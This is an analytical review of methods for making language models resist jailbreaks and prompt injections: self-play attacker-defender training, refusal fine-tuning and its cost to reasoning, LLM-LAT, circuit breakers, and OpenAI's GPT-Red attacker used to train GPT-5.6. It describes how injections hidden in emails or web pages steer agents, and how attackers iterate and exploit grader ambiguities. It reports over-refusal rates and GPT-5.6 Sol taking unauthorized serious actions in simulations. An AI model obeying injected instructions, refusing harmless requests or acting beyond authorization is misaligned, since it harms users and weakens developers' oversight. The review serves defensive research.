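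Auxiliary SFT also brings the two methods closer on safety. On the four ordinary chat models, self-play's lead on WildJailbreak was 17 to 28 points without auxiliary SFT and 5 to 13 points with it. Adding the chat examples raised attack success after self-play but lowered it after defender-only training.

### Where the headline figures come from

Liu and colleagues report that self-play improves safety robustness by 17.33% over defender-only training with SFT. This figure covers only the 14-billion-parameter model. It appears to be the average relative improvement across 11 benchmarks, since calculating that average from the rounded published scores gives 17.25%.

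More than half of that average comes from the plain harmful prompts in WildGuardTest, where attack success fell from 0.3% to 0.0%, which counts as a 100% improvement. Without this benchmark, the average is about 9%. The full calculation gives about 14% for the abliterated Llama, 9% for Qwen2.5 3B, less than 1% for Qwen2.5 7B and slightly less than zero for the ordinary Llama.

Averaging relative changes also makes over-refusal look small. On the 14-billion-parameter model, compliance with disguised harmless prompts was 98.8% after defender-only training and 96.9% after self-play. The average counts this as a 1.9% loss, although the rate of failure to comply rose from 1.2% to 3.1%.

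The preprint's abstract gives a much larger figure, a 65.5% improvement on WildJailbreak over defenders trained against static attackers. This figure matches a comparison between the abliterated Llama's self-play run with auxiliary SFT (24.0% attack success) and its defender-only run without it (69.5%). When both runs include auxiliary SFT, the improvement is 44%.

### How much of the gap comes from the learning attacker

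Some of the differences in the table are too small to trust. The abliterated Llama's self-play scores match averages over eight checkpoints, with a reported spread of ±8.1 points for attack success and ±7.1 for compliance. Its 19-point lead on attack success is well outside that spread, but its 8.8-point loss of compliance is only slightly outside. For the ordinary Llama, attack success after self-play with SFT is 19.2% instead of 21.4% in another comparison in the same paper, so a 4.5-point lead is fairly weak evidence. Still, self-play led on WildJailbreak in all five cases, which would happen one time in 32 if each result were a coin toss.

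Even if self-play's lead over defender-only training is real, much of it could come from training on disguised prompts at all, rather than from having an attacker that learns. Both methods start from the same plain seed prompts, but self-play rewrites half of them as disguised prompts, while the defender-only model apparently never trains on any. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, adding disguised examples to ordinary SFT nearly eliminated harmful answers to such prompts without a learning attacker.

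Training a defender on a fixed set of disguised prompts, or on rewrites from a frozen attacker, would distinguish between the two explanations. Liu and colleagues did neither. The two groups that froze an attacker got opposite results on safety. Compared with training against a learning attacker, training against a frozen one left AdvGame's defender more vulnerable to attacks and the defender in *MAGIC* less vulnerable.

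There are still reasons to expect a learning attacker to help. During training, the defender-only model quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its prompts and refused correctly more often than the self-play model. It then did worse on disguised prompts in the benchmarks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The training algorithm may also contribute. If every answer in a batch earns the full reward, subtracting the mean leaves only small differences in the KL penalty, so the defender learns nothing more about safety from that batch. An attacker that keeps finding weaknesses prevents this by keeping some rewards low.

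The attacker also benefits from an opponent that learns. Against a fixed defender, the first tactic that works keeps working, which would explain why the attacker-only run used one tactic for 86.3% of its rewrites, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacker's. A defender trained mainly on one tactic might learn to resist it and stay vulnerable to the rest. This is plausible but untested here, because nobody trained a defender on the attacker-only run's prompts.

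Rewarding the attacker for diversity, as TriPlay-RL does, may prevent such a collapse about as well as training it against a learning defender. Wang and colleagues compared their Safety Self-Play attacker with Jailbreak-R1, whose training rewards diversity directly. Against six target models, the two attackers' success rates differed by at most 1.5 points, and their diversity scores were nearly identical.

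### What the diversity measures miss

Liu and colleagues measured the variety of attacks in three main ways, two of which are Self-BLEU and embedding similarity. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the attacks share. Embedding similarity uses a model called SBERT to turn each attack into a vector, then compares the vectors' directions, so attacks with similar meanings score as similar. The preprint's 21.8% gain in diversity over attacker-only training was measured using embedding similarity.

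The third measure is based on GPT-4o's labels, one for each rewrite from the list of 35 tactics. If $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

and $2^H$ is the effective number of tactics. An attacker that uses four tactics equally often has an entropy of 2 and an effective number of 4. The self-play attacker's entropy was 2.20 and the attacker-only run's was 0.90, which gives the effective numbers of 4.6 and 1.9.

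A reworded attack can look new under Self-BLEU. Embedding similarity depends on a request's subject as well as its tactic, so the same trick applied to forgery and to stalking may look like two different attacks. The attacker-only run also kept producing requests about disinformation campaigns, whatever the seed was about, so its low diversity score reflects unfaithful rewriting as well as a shortage of tactics.

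The tactic labels avoid these two problems, but they allow only one tactic per attack and don't cover tactics outside the list. They also show that the self-play attacker's range was still narrow, with five of the 35 tactics accounting for 99% of its rewrites. On harmless seeds its advantage was smaller, with an effective number of 4.9 compared with 3.3.

In their main text, Liu and colleagues report a perplexity of 24.74 for attacks from self-play with SFT and 8.62 for those from attacker-only training. In their appendix, however, they give 8.62 as the figure for the untrained model. If the appendix is right, they have published no perplexity figure for the attacker-only run.

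More varied attacks don't always produce a safer defender. In the training curves, self-play without hidden reasoning had the least diverse attacks. Yet on three of the five models, its defender had a lower WildJailbreak attack success rate than the one trained with hidden reasoning. All three defenders also refused harmless prompts more often, so part of their safety was probably general caution.

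Attacks that adapt to each defender would be a better test of whether the attacker's learning helped the defender. Liu and colleagues ran three such attacks on the Qwen models. One of them, PAIR, uses another language model to keep rewording a request until it works. It succeeded 21.8% of the time against the untrained 14-billion-parameter model and 10.8% after self-play. But they report these tests only for the untrained and self-play models, so a defender-only model might have improved as much.

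### What the attacker costs in training time

Without auxiliary SFT, self-play took 47% longer than defender-only training on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% longer on Qwen2.5 7B, close to the 50% increase in training samples. Self-play needed no extra GPU memory because one model plays both attacker and defender.

Liu and colleagues describe the total times for self-play and defender-only training with auxiliary SFT as nearly identical. This is true for Llama, where self-play took 3 hours 33 minutes and defender-only training took 3 hours 35 minutes. But on Qwen, self-play took 2 hours 59 minutes, 15% longer than the 2 hours 35 minutes for defender-only training.

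The Llama result is odd because auxiliary SFT added 105 minutes to the defender-only run but only 50 to the self-play run. Self-play will probably take somewhat longer than defender-only training. The four runs with SFT each used 10 to 14 GPU-hours, so the difference is an hour or two of GPU time at this scale.

### How supervised refusal training works, and the safety tax

In supervised refusal training, a developer pairs harmful questions with refusals and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. The method uses the same loss as auxiliary SFT but different target answers. It takes little compute because the model generates no text during training and no judge has to score its output.

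In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how supervised safety fine-tuning affects large reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main model was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on worked reasoning. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with refusals from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal examples have short, fixed reasoning before the refusal, while the reasoning in SafeChain is much longer. All figures in the table are percentages.

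| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability less, but left the model less safe than DirectRefusal did. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax. Training on eight H200 GPUs took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, which is at most 2 GPU-hours for a model about four times as large as the ones in the self-play timings.

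These figures come from a harsh version of SFT. The examples were all refusals of harmful questions, with no ordinary problems to maintain the model's skills, and the learning rate was a hundred times Self-RedTeam's starting rate. Training on a thousand short chains of thought may also have taught the model to reason briefly about everything.

The source of the answers seems to matter too. Fine-tuning another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by only one point. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain answers. The safety gain was also small, as harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

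Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on the smaller s1.1-7B. Before training, the model reworded each example's reasoning and answer in its own style. A filter then restored the original text when it detected a rewrite that was too long or commented on the task.

| Training data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, reworded |
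|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

The untrained model scored 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time, so rewording recovered much of the lost reasoning without giving up much safety. Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning drops because the training answers differ from the model's own way of writing. This would support Self-RedTeam's use of self-distilled data for auxiliary supervised fine-tuning.

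Rewording may also have helped by breaking up repetitive patterns in the training data. It helped most on DirectRefusal, which uses fixed reasoning, and R1-ACT, which follows a set three-step structure. STAR-1, which has more deliberative reasoning, gained only 3.4 points. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as 10 examples produced effective refusals, so a developer may be able to avoid much of the damage by training on less data.

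### Over-refusal after supervised and reinforcement training

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised and reinforcement methods on reasoning models in *SAVeR²*, though without a learning attacker. Their method uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for safe reasoning, harmless content, consistency between reasoning and answer, and useful advice. They also trained a version with harmless prompts that look harmful, rewarding the model for answering them. The table averages two safety benchmarks and three over-refusal benchmarks.

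| Training | Type | Safe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| SafeChain | SFT | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| STAR-1 | SFT | 94.3% | 35.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | SFT | 97.1% | 64.7% |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | Reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | Reinforcement learning | 96.1% | 22.3% |

The supervised models that became safe also refused a third to two-thirds of the harmless prompts. Reinforcement learning alone didn't prevent this, since SAVeR² refused nearly half of them when it trained without harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts to the training more than halved the refusals but lowered safety by 3 points. The choice of training prompts apparently matters at least as much as the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

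Reinforcement learning preserved general skills somewhat better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Sun and colleagues tested GRPO with a single safety reward, which amounts to defender-only training. It lowered average scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge by 3.8 points on a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points on a 14-billion-parameter one. SFT on STAR-1 lowered them by 4.0 and 4.7 points, respectively. The methods used different training data, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

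SAVeR² also trains on ordinary reasoning problems and limits how far the safety updates can interfere with them. If $g_s$ is the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ that of the reasoning loss, training replaces the safety gradient with

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

When the two gradients conflict, the formula removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning; when they agree, it leaves the safety gradient unchanged. For example, if $g_s = (3,-1)$ and $g_r = (0,2)$, their inner product is −2 and the corrected gradient is $(3,0)$. To first order, a small step in that direction leaves the reasoning loss unchanged. Self-RedTeam adds its game and chat gradients without this correction.

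On the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the correction modestly lowered the MATH-500 score, from 93.1% to 90.6%, and the LiveCodeBench score, from 33.7% to 32.5%. With the full method, average general scores stayed within 0.7 points of the untrained model's at 7B and were slightly higher than the untrained model's at 14B. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance, but "inevitable" now looks too strong, at least for the benchmarks compared here.

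### Self-play has no direct comparison with refusal training

Neither of the main self-play papers compares the method with plain SFT on refusals. Liu and colleagues use SFT only to train the model to answer harmless prompts helpfully. Wang and colleagues compare Safety Self-Play with nine other defences, but not with plain refusal SFT or defender-only reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that self-play requires more training resources than SFT.

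The safety tax results aren't directly comparable with the self-play results. The former come from reasoning models and the latter from ordinary chat models, and the benchmarks and training data also differ. Comparing the 31-point loss from DirectRefusal with Self-RedTeam's steady MMLU scores would make self-play look far better than the evidence supports.

A fair test would start both methods from the same chat model. The supervised run would train on harmful and harmless WildJailbreak prompts, both plain and disguised, with answers in the model's own style. It would also use the same auxiliary chat examples as the other run. *WildTeaming at Scale* reported good results from a similar mixture, with only a small loss of chat quality, so this baseline could be hard to beat.

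### Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers

Some defences work on the model's internal activations instead of using written attack prompts. Latent adversarial training uses an optimizer to find small changes to the activations that would make the model give a harmful answer, and trains the model to stay safe despite them. Circuit breakers change how the model represents harmful content, so that it can't continue a harmful answer once it has started. Another part of circuit-breaker training keeps the representations of ordinary text close to the originals.

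Liu and colleagues ran both defences themselves on two models. The latent method is LLM-LAT, and the self-play rows include auxiliary SFT. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Compliance, disguised harmless prompts | XSTest benign compliance | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 67.5 | 54.0 | 98.4 | 92.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-play | 19.2 | 21.3 | 90.8 | 94.8 | 22.0 |
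| Llama 3.1 8B | LLM-LAT | 13.8 | 1.0 | 82.4 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Circuit breakers | 31.2 | 5.0 | 89.2 | 93.6 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 86.4 | 39.0 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-play | 48.4 | 21.7 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LLM-LAT | 22.8 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 55.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Circuit breakers | 86.5 | 36.3 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 35.5 |

LLM-LAT had the lowest attack success rates on both models but also the worst over-refusal. After this training, the Llama model complied with almost none of XSTest's harmless questions, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by more than half. The Qwen model kept most of its chat quality but failed to comply with nearly half of those questions.

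Circuit breakers did better on Llama than the paper's verdict of "limited impact" suggests. They protected the model less well than self-play did on WildJailbreak but much better on DAN, and they did not lower its chat score. On Qwen they had almost no effect.

The Qwen result conflicts with tests by Wang and colleagues on the same model. All six types of attack succeeded at least 38.6% of the time without circuit breakers and at most 16.2% of the time with them. Safety Self-Play still did better than circuit breakers against five of the six. The two studies used different evaluations, but they probably also set up circuit breakers differently, because the defence worked well in one and had no effect in the other.

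Liu and colleagues point out that LLM-LAT and circuit breakers depend on choices such as which layers to train, whereas Self-RedTeam's settings carried over from Llama to Qwen without adjustment. That is a practical advantage for self-play. But because the other two methods depend on these choices, their poor results may be due more to their settings than to the limits of the methods.

### Choosing a method

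The choice between self-play and defender-only training depends partly on how many of a service's suspicious-looking prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000 disguised prompts, 100 harmful and 900 harmless. Based on the WildJailbreak results with auxiliary SFT, choosing self-play for Qwen2.5 14B would prevent about 13 harmful answers but leave about 17 more harmless prompts unanswered. For the abliterated Llama, it would prevent about 19 harmful answers but leave about 79 more harmless prompts unanswered.

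For a Qwen chat model whose main risk is disguised requests, self-play with auxiliary SFT is a reasonable choice. The case is strongest at 14 billion parameters, where the chat score was also higher. At 7 billion, defender-only training did better on five of the nine harm benchmarks, so the choice depends on how much weight the developer gives disguised attacks.

For the ordinary Llama model, defender-only training with SFT looks like the better starting point. It did better on most harm benchmarks, on chat and on compliance, and it doesn't require the developer to monitor an attacker that sometimes refuses to attack. Circuit breakers are also worth trying, as long as the developer checks that they work against the attacks that matter.

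A model with little or no safety training has the most to gain from self-play. But after self-play, the abliterated Llama failed to comply with almost one in five disguised harmless prompts. If that is too many, defender-only training produces a somewhat less safe model that complies with 89.4% of them, still well below the original 99.2%.

SFT is the obvious method to try first on a small budget. The data should include disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the model being trained should reword any answers that another model wrote. For a reasoning model, the developer should test mathematics before and after training, because DirectRefusal would have looked excellent on refusal scores alone. At least with the settings tested here, LLM-LAT suits only systems where needless refusals do almost no harm.

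A developer who is unsure can run defender-only training first and add the attacker if the model still complies with too many disguised requests. The prompts, the judge and most of the training code stay the same.

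## Self-play in the training of a deployed model

The self-play experiments described so far used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. In 2026, OpenAI used self-play at a much larger scale for GPT-5.6, a family of models released that July. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), who work for OpenAI, describe in *GPT-Red* how the company trained an attacker of that name and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI is therefore reporting on its own attacker and defender.

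### Attacks hidden in what an assistant reads

GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which make a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. In a direct injection, the user sends a message meant to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the hostile instruction is in something the model reads while it works, such as an email, web page or file.

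If a user asks an assistant to summarize the day's email and one message contains a prompt injection, such as an instruction to send private files to a stranger, the assistant should ignore the instruction and finish the summary. This response is both safe and useful, whereas refusing a harmful request means withholding what the user asked for. Prompt injections are therefore an easier case for preserving capability, and good results on them don't show that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests with equally little loss of capability.

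### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender to carry it out, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data.
2. It chooses one place that the attacker may edit, such as a single search result.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it. Only the final version counts.
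4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker earns nothing for it.
5. The defender continues the task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns reward if the attack works. The defender earns reward for resisting it and completing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Self-RedTeam's attacker writes its prompt without seeing how the defender responds, whereas GPT-Red can revise its attack after seeing a response. In a test with a frozen attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that revising one attack after each response succeeded more often than making the same number of separate attempts.

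GPT-Red's training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 production model, so few developers could repeat OpenAI's experiment at a similar scale.

### GPT-5.6 did not play both roles

The blog post accompanying the paper, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), explains that GPT-Red finished training before it generated attacks for GPT-5.6. OpenAI then added those attacks to GPT-5.6's ordinary reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 didn't have to learn to attack, and GPT-Red didn't adapt as GPT-5.6 became more resistant.

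GPT-5.6's adversarial training was closer to defender-only training on unusually strong attacks than to self-play. The self-play happened earlier, between GPT-Red and other defenders. Wallace and colleagues describe those defenders as learning alongside the attacker, but also say the final run used past models up to GPT-5.5, so some defenders may have been frozen.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate so that the public never gets access to the malicious skills it learned. The separation also avoids any conflict between attacking and defending in the same weights, which La Malfa and colleagues warned about. GPT-5.6 can therefore show only whether attacks from self-play make good training data for another model, not whether one model can play both roles without losing capability.

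A feedback loop still runs from one release to the next. OpenAI trained earlier production models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the blog post. GPT-5.5 then became the starting point for GPT-Red.

### Three protections for capability

The first protection is the defender's reward for finishing its task. A defender that stopped work whenever it saw suspicious text would resist every attack but finish none of the tasks. It would earn nothing if the reward requires both resisting the attack and finishing the task, whereas blanket refusal in Self-RedTeam can earn half the maximum reward.

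OpenAI also builds the attack scenarios from tasks it already uses to train useful skills. The attacker might edit a web page during a research task, an email during an office task or a file during a coding task. When it replaces an image, the new image must keep the facts needed to answer the user's question. The defender therefore practises ordinary work while it learns to resist attacks. Self-RedTeam's game includes no such work, so it needs separate chat examples.

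GPT-5.6 also trained on a wide range of ordinary tasks that contained no attacks. These tasks probably serve a similar purpose to auxiliary SFT, although OpenAI uses reinforcement learning for them. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on ordinary tasks to preserve its instruction following, coding interaction and honesty.

Training on the direct-injection scenarios might even improve instruction following. Many give the defender a rule that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN or always answering in a fixed format, and the attacker tries to make it break the rule. IFEval tests similar skills, but Wallace and colleagues don't report an IFEval score, so this benefit is only plausible.

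A faulty checker can have the opposite effect. In one scenario, the developer's rule banned emojis and pictograms, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The checker counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A defender that learned from this exchange would become less willing to answer in Chinese, a form of over-refusal. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited such ambiguities.

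The scenarios for harmful requests protect less against over-refusal. A grader measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible, and the defender is trained to keep that score low. Refusing every request would do this perfectly, so any pressure to remain helpful has to come from the other tasks in the training mix.

### Frozen attackers, learning attackers and several defenders

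Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to learn. They trained a smaller GPT-5 model to resist direct injections against each of three attackers. The first was a frozen model that wrote attacks from instructions, the second was a frozen model that could also try its attacks on the defender, and the third learned through self-play. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust.

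This agrees with the result from AdvGame rather than the one from *MAGIC*, but the test probably favoured self-play. Four of OpenAI's six evaluation sets of direct injections came from trained attackers, and a fifth mixed attacks from trained and frozen ones, so a defender trained against a learning attacker had probably seen more attacks like these.

The comparison also covers only robustness. Training against a frozen attacker harmed chat quality in *MAGIC*, but Wallace and colleagues don't report whether it did so in their work.

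Training only the attacker produced a narrow attacker, as in small models. The attacker did well against the defender it trained against but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on one type of attack. In early runs, self-play with a single defender often led to the same problem.

OpenAI's solution was to use several defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would beat them all. In one run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders, then tested the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. These attacks didn't always work, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

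All nine defenders in that run were frozen, so varied opponents can apparently keep attacks varied even when no opponent is learning. A developer with a small budget could train an attacker against several frozen open models before paying to train a defender alongside it.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists injections

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people tried to plant indirect prompt injections. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

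Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out indirect attacks and tasks | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, plus datasets and a coding domain left out of training | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| Held-out red-teaming exercise | New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
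| Human attacks | Fixed attacks from the same competition | Resisted 100%, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Fixed attacks from a specialized attacker | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The held-out tests in the first row are hard because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They show that the model's resistance carries over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but many of those attacks still work. The perfect score against human attacks is less informative, since people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't adapt them to it.

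The red-teaming exercise let the attacker adapt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the flagship model, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. Direct injections succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Luna's slightly lower rate may not reflect better judgement because, as OpenAI notes, a model that does less is naturally harder to attack.

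These rates are averages per attempt, and an attacker can try again. At a rate of 3.77%, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so the actual chance could be quite different. The exercise also left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, which would block some attacks.

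GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker that tested it. The test scenarios were new, but GPT-Red used the same methods as in training, so an attacker with different methods might succeed more often.

The results also don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in much more than its training on injections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, shows gradual progress on a set of attacks delivered through search results and other tools. GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of them, GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0%. Attacks from GPT-Red's precursors may have contributed to the earlier part of that rise.

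### Harmful requests improved much less

GPT-Red received less training on jailbreaks than on injections, and GPT-5.6's results reflect this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol performed similarly to GPT-5.5 on jailbreaks that adapt over several turns. It also reported that Sol refused only 59% of requests in jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks, while the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%.

The UK's AI Security Institute also got past the full set of safeguards. In every round of its tests, it found universal jailbreaks that worked across many different requests for help with cyberattacks. It often needed only hours, although it had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would. So GPT-5.6's strong resistance to injections is not evidence that it reliably refuses harmful requests.

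### Over-refusal and general capability

Wallace and colleagues say they measured over-refusal but give no figure for it. The blog post makes the broader claim that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected", also without figures.

The figures below are from the system card. All are percentages except the HealthBench scores, which are length-adjusted grades from 0 to 100 for open-ended answers to health questions.

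| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology requests without over-refusal | 91.7 | 98.9 |
| Safe answers to severe biology requests | 95.8 | 94.3 |
| Safe answers to biology requests with both good and bad uses | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| Safe answers on gore | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 |

Over-refusal in biology fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, with a small loss of safety. GPT-Red probably contributed little to this change, since OpenAI says it added training data specifically to correct weak spots in what the model refused and over-refused. The same measure was only 69.6% for GPT-5.4, so it can change a lot between releases.

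The HealthBench results suggest that chat quality held up, at least on health questions, and that Sol's answers did not get worse as they got shorter, unlike those in Self-RedTeam. On HealthBench Professional, Sol scored higher even though its answers were about 15% shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) also reports shorter answers and a higher HealthBench score for the August versions of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, with Sol scoring 55.0 and GPT-5.5 Instant 51.4.

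The model can refuse harmless requests, and separate classifiers run by OpenAI can also block an answer. The company's cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and it acknowledges that this causes friction for harmless users. The biology figures cover the model's own responses, so they don't include answers that a classifier would block.

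Rewarding an agent for finishing the task could also make it more likely to take serious actions that the user hasn't authorized, which these measures would miss. In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the rates stayed low. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence is partly responsible. Training an agent to continue despite interference might add to that persistence. This is speculation, but a developer who copies the reward should check for unauthorized actions.

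### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and resistance to its direct injections reached 99.99%. By the same calculation as before, the chance that at least one of 20 independent indirect attempts succeeds would now be about 4%.

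Astra also got better at handling harmful requests. In one jailbreak test, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so the result depends less on attacks like those in its training. OpenAI credits its robustness training in general, so how much of the improvement came from self-play is unknown.

OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones, and supports this with a plot of safety against helpfulness. General capability also rose, as OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

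Such gains show that a model can train on these attacks and still become more capable. They can't show that the attacks did no harm, because the many other improvements in a new release could hide a loss. Even comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 doesn't isolate the attacks' effect, since GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. OpenAI could measure the effect by training two copies of one checkpoint on the same ordinary tasks, adding GPT-Red's attacks for only one copy, and publishing the over-refusal and chat scores of both.
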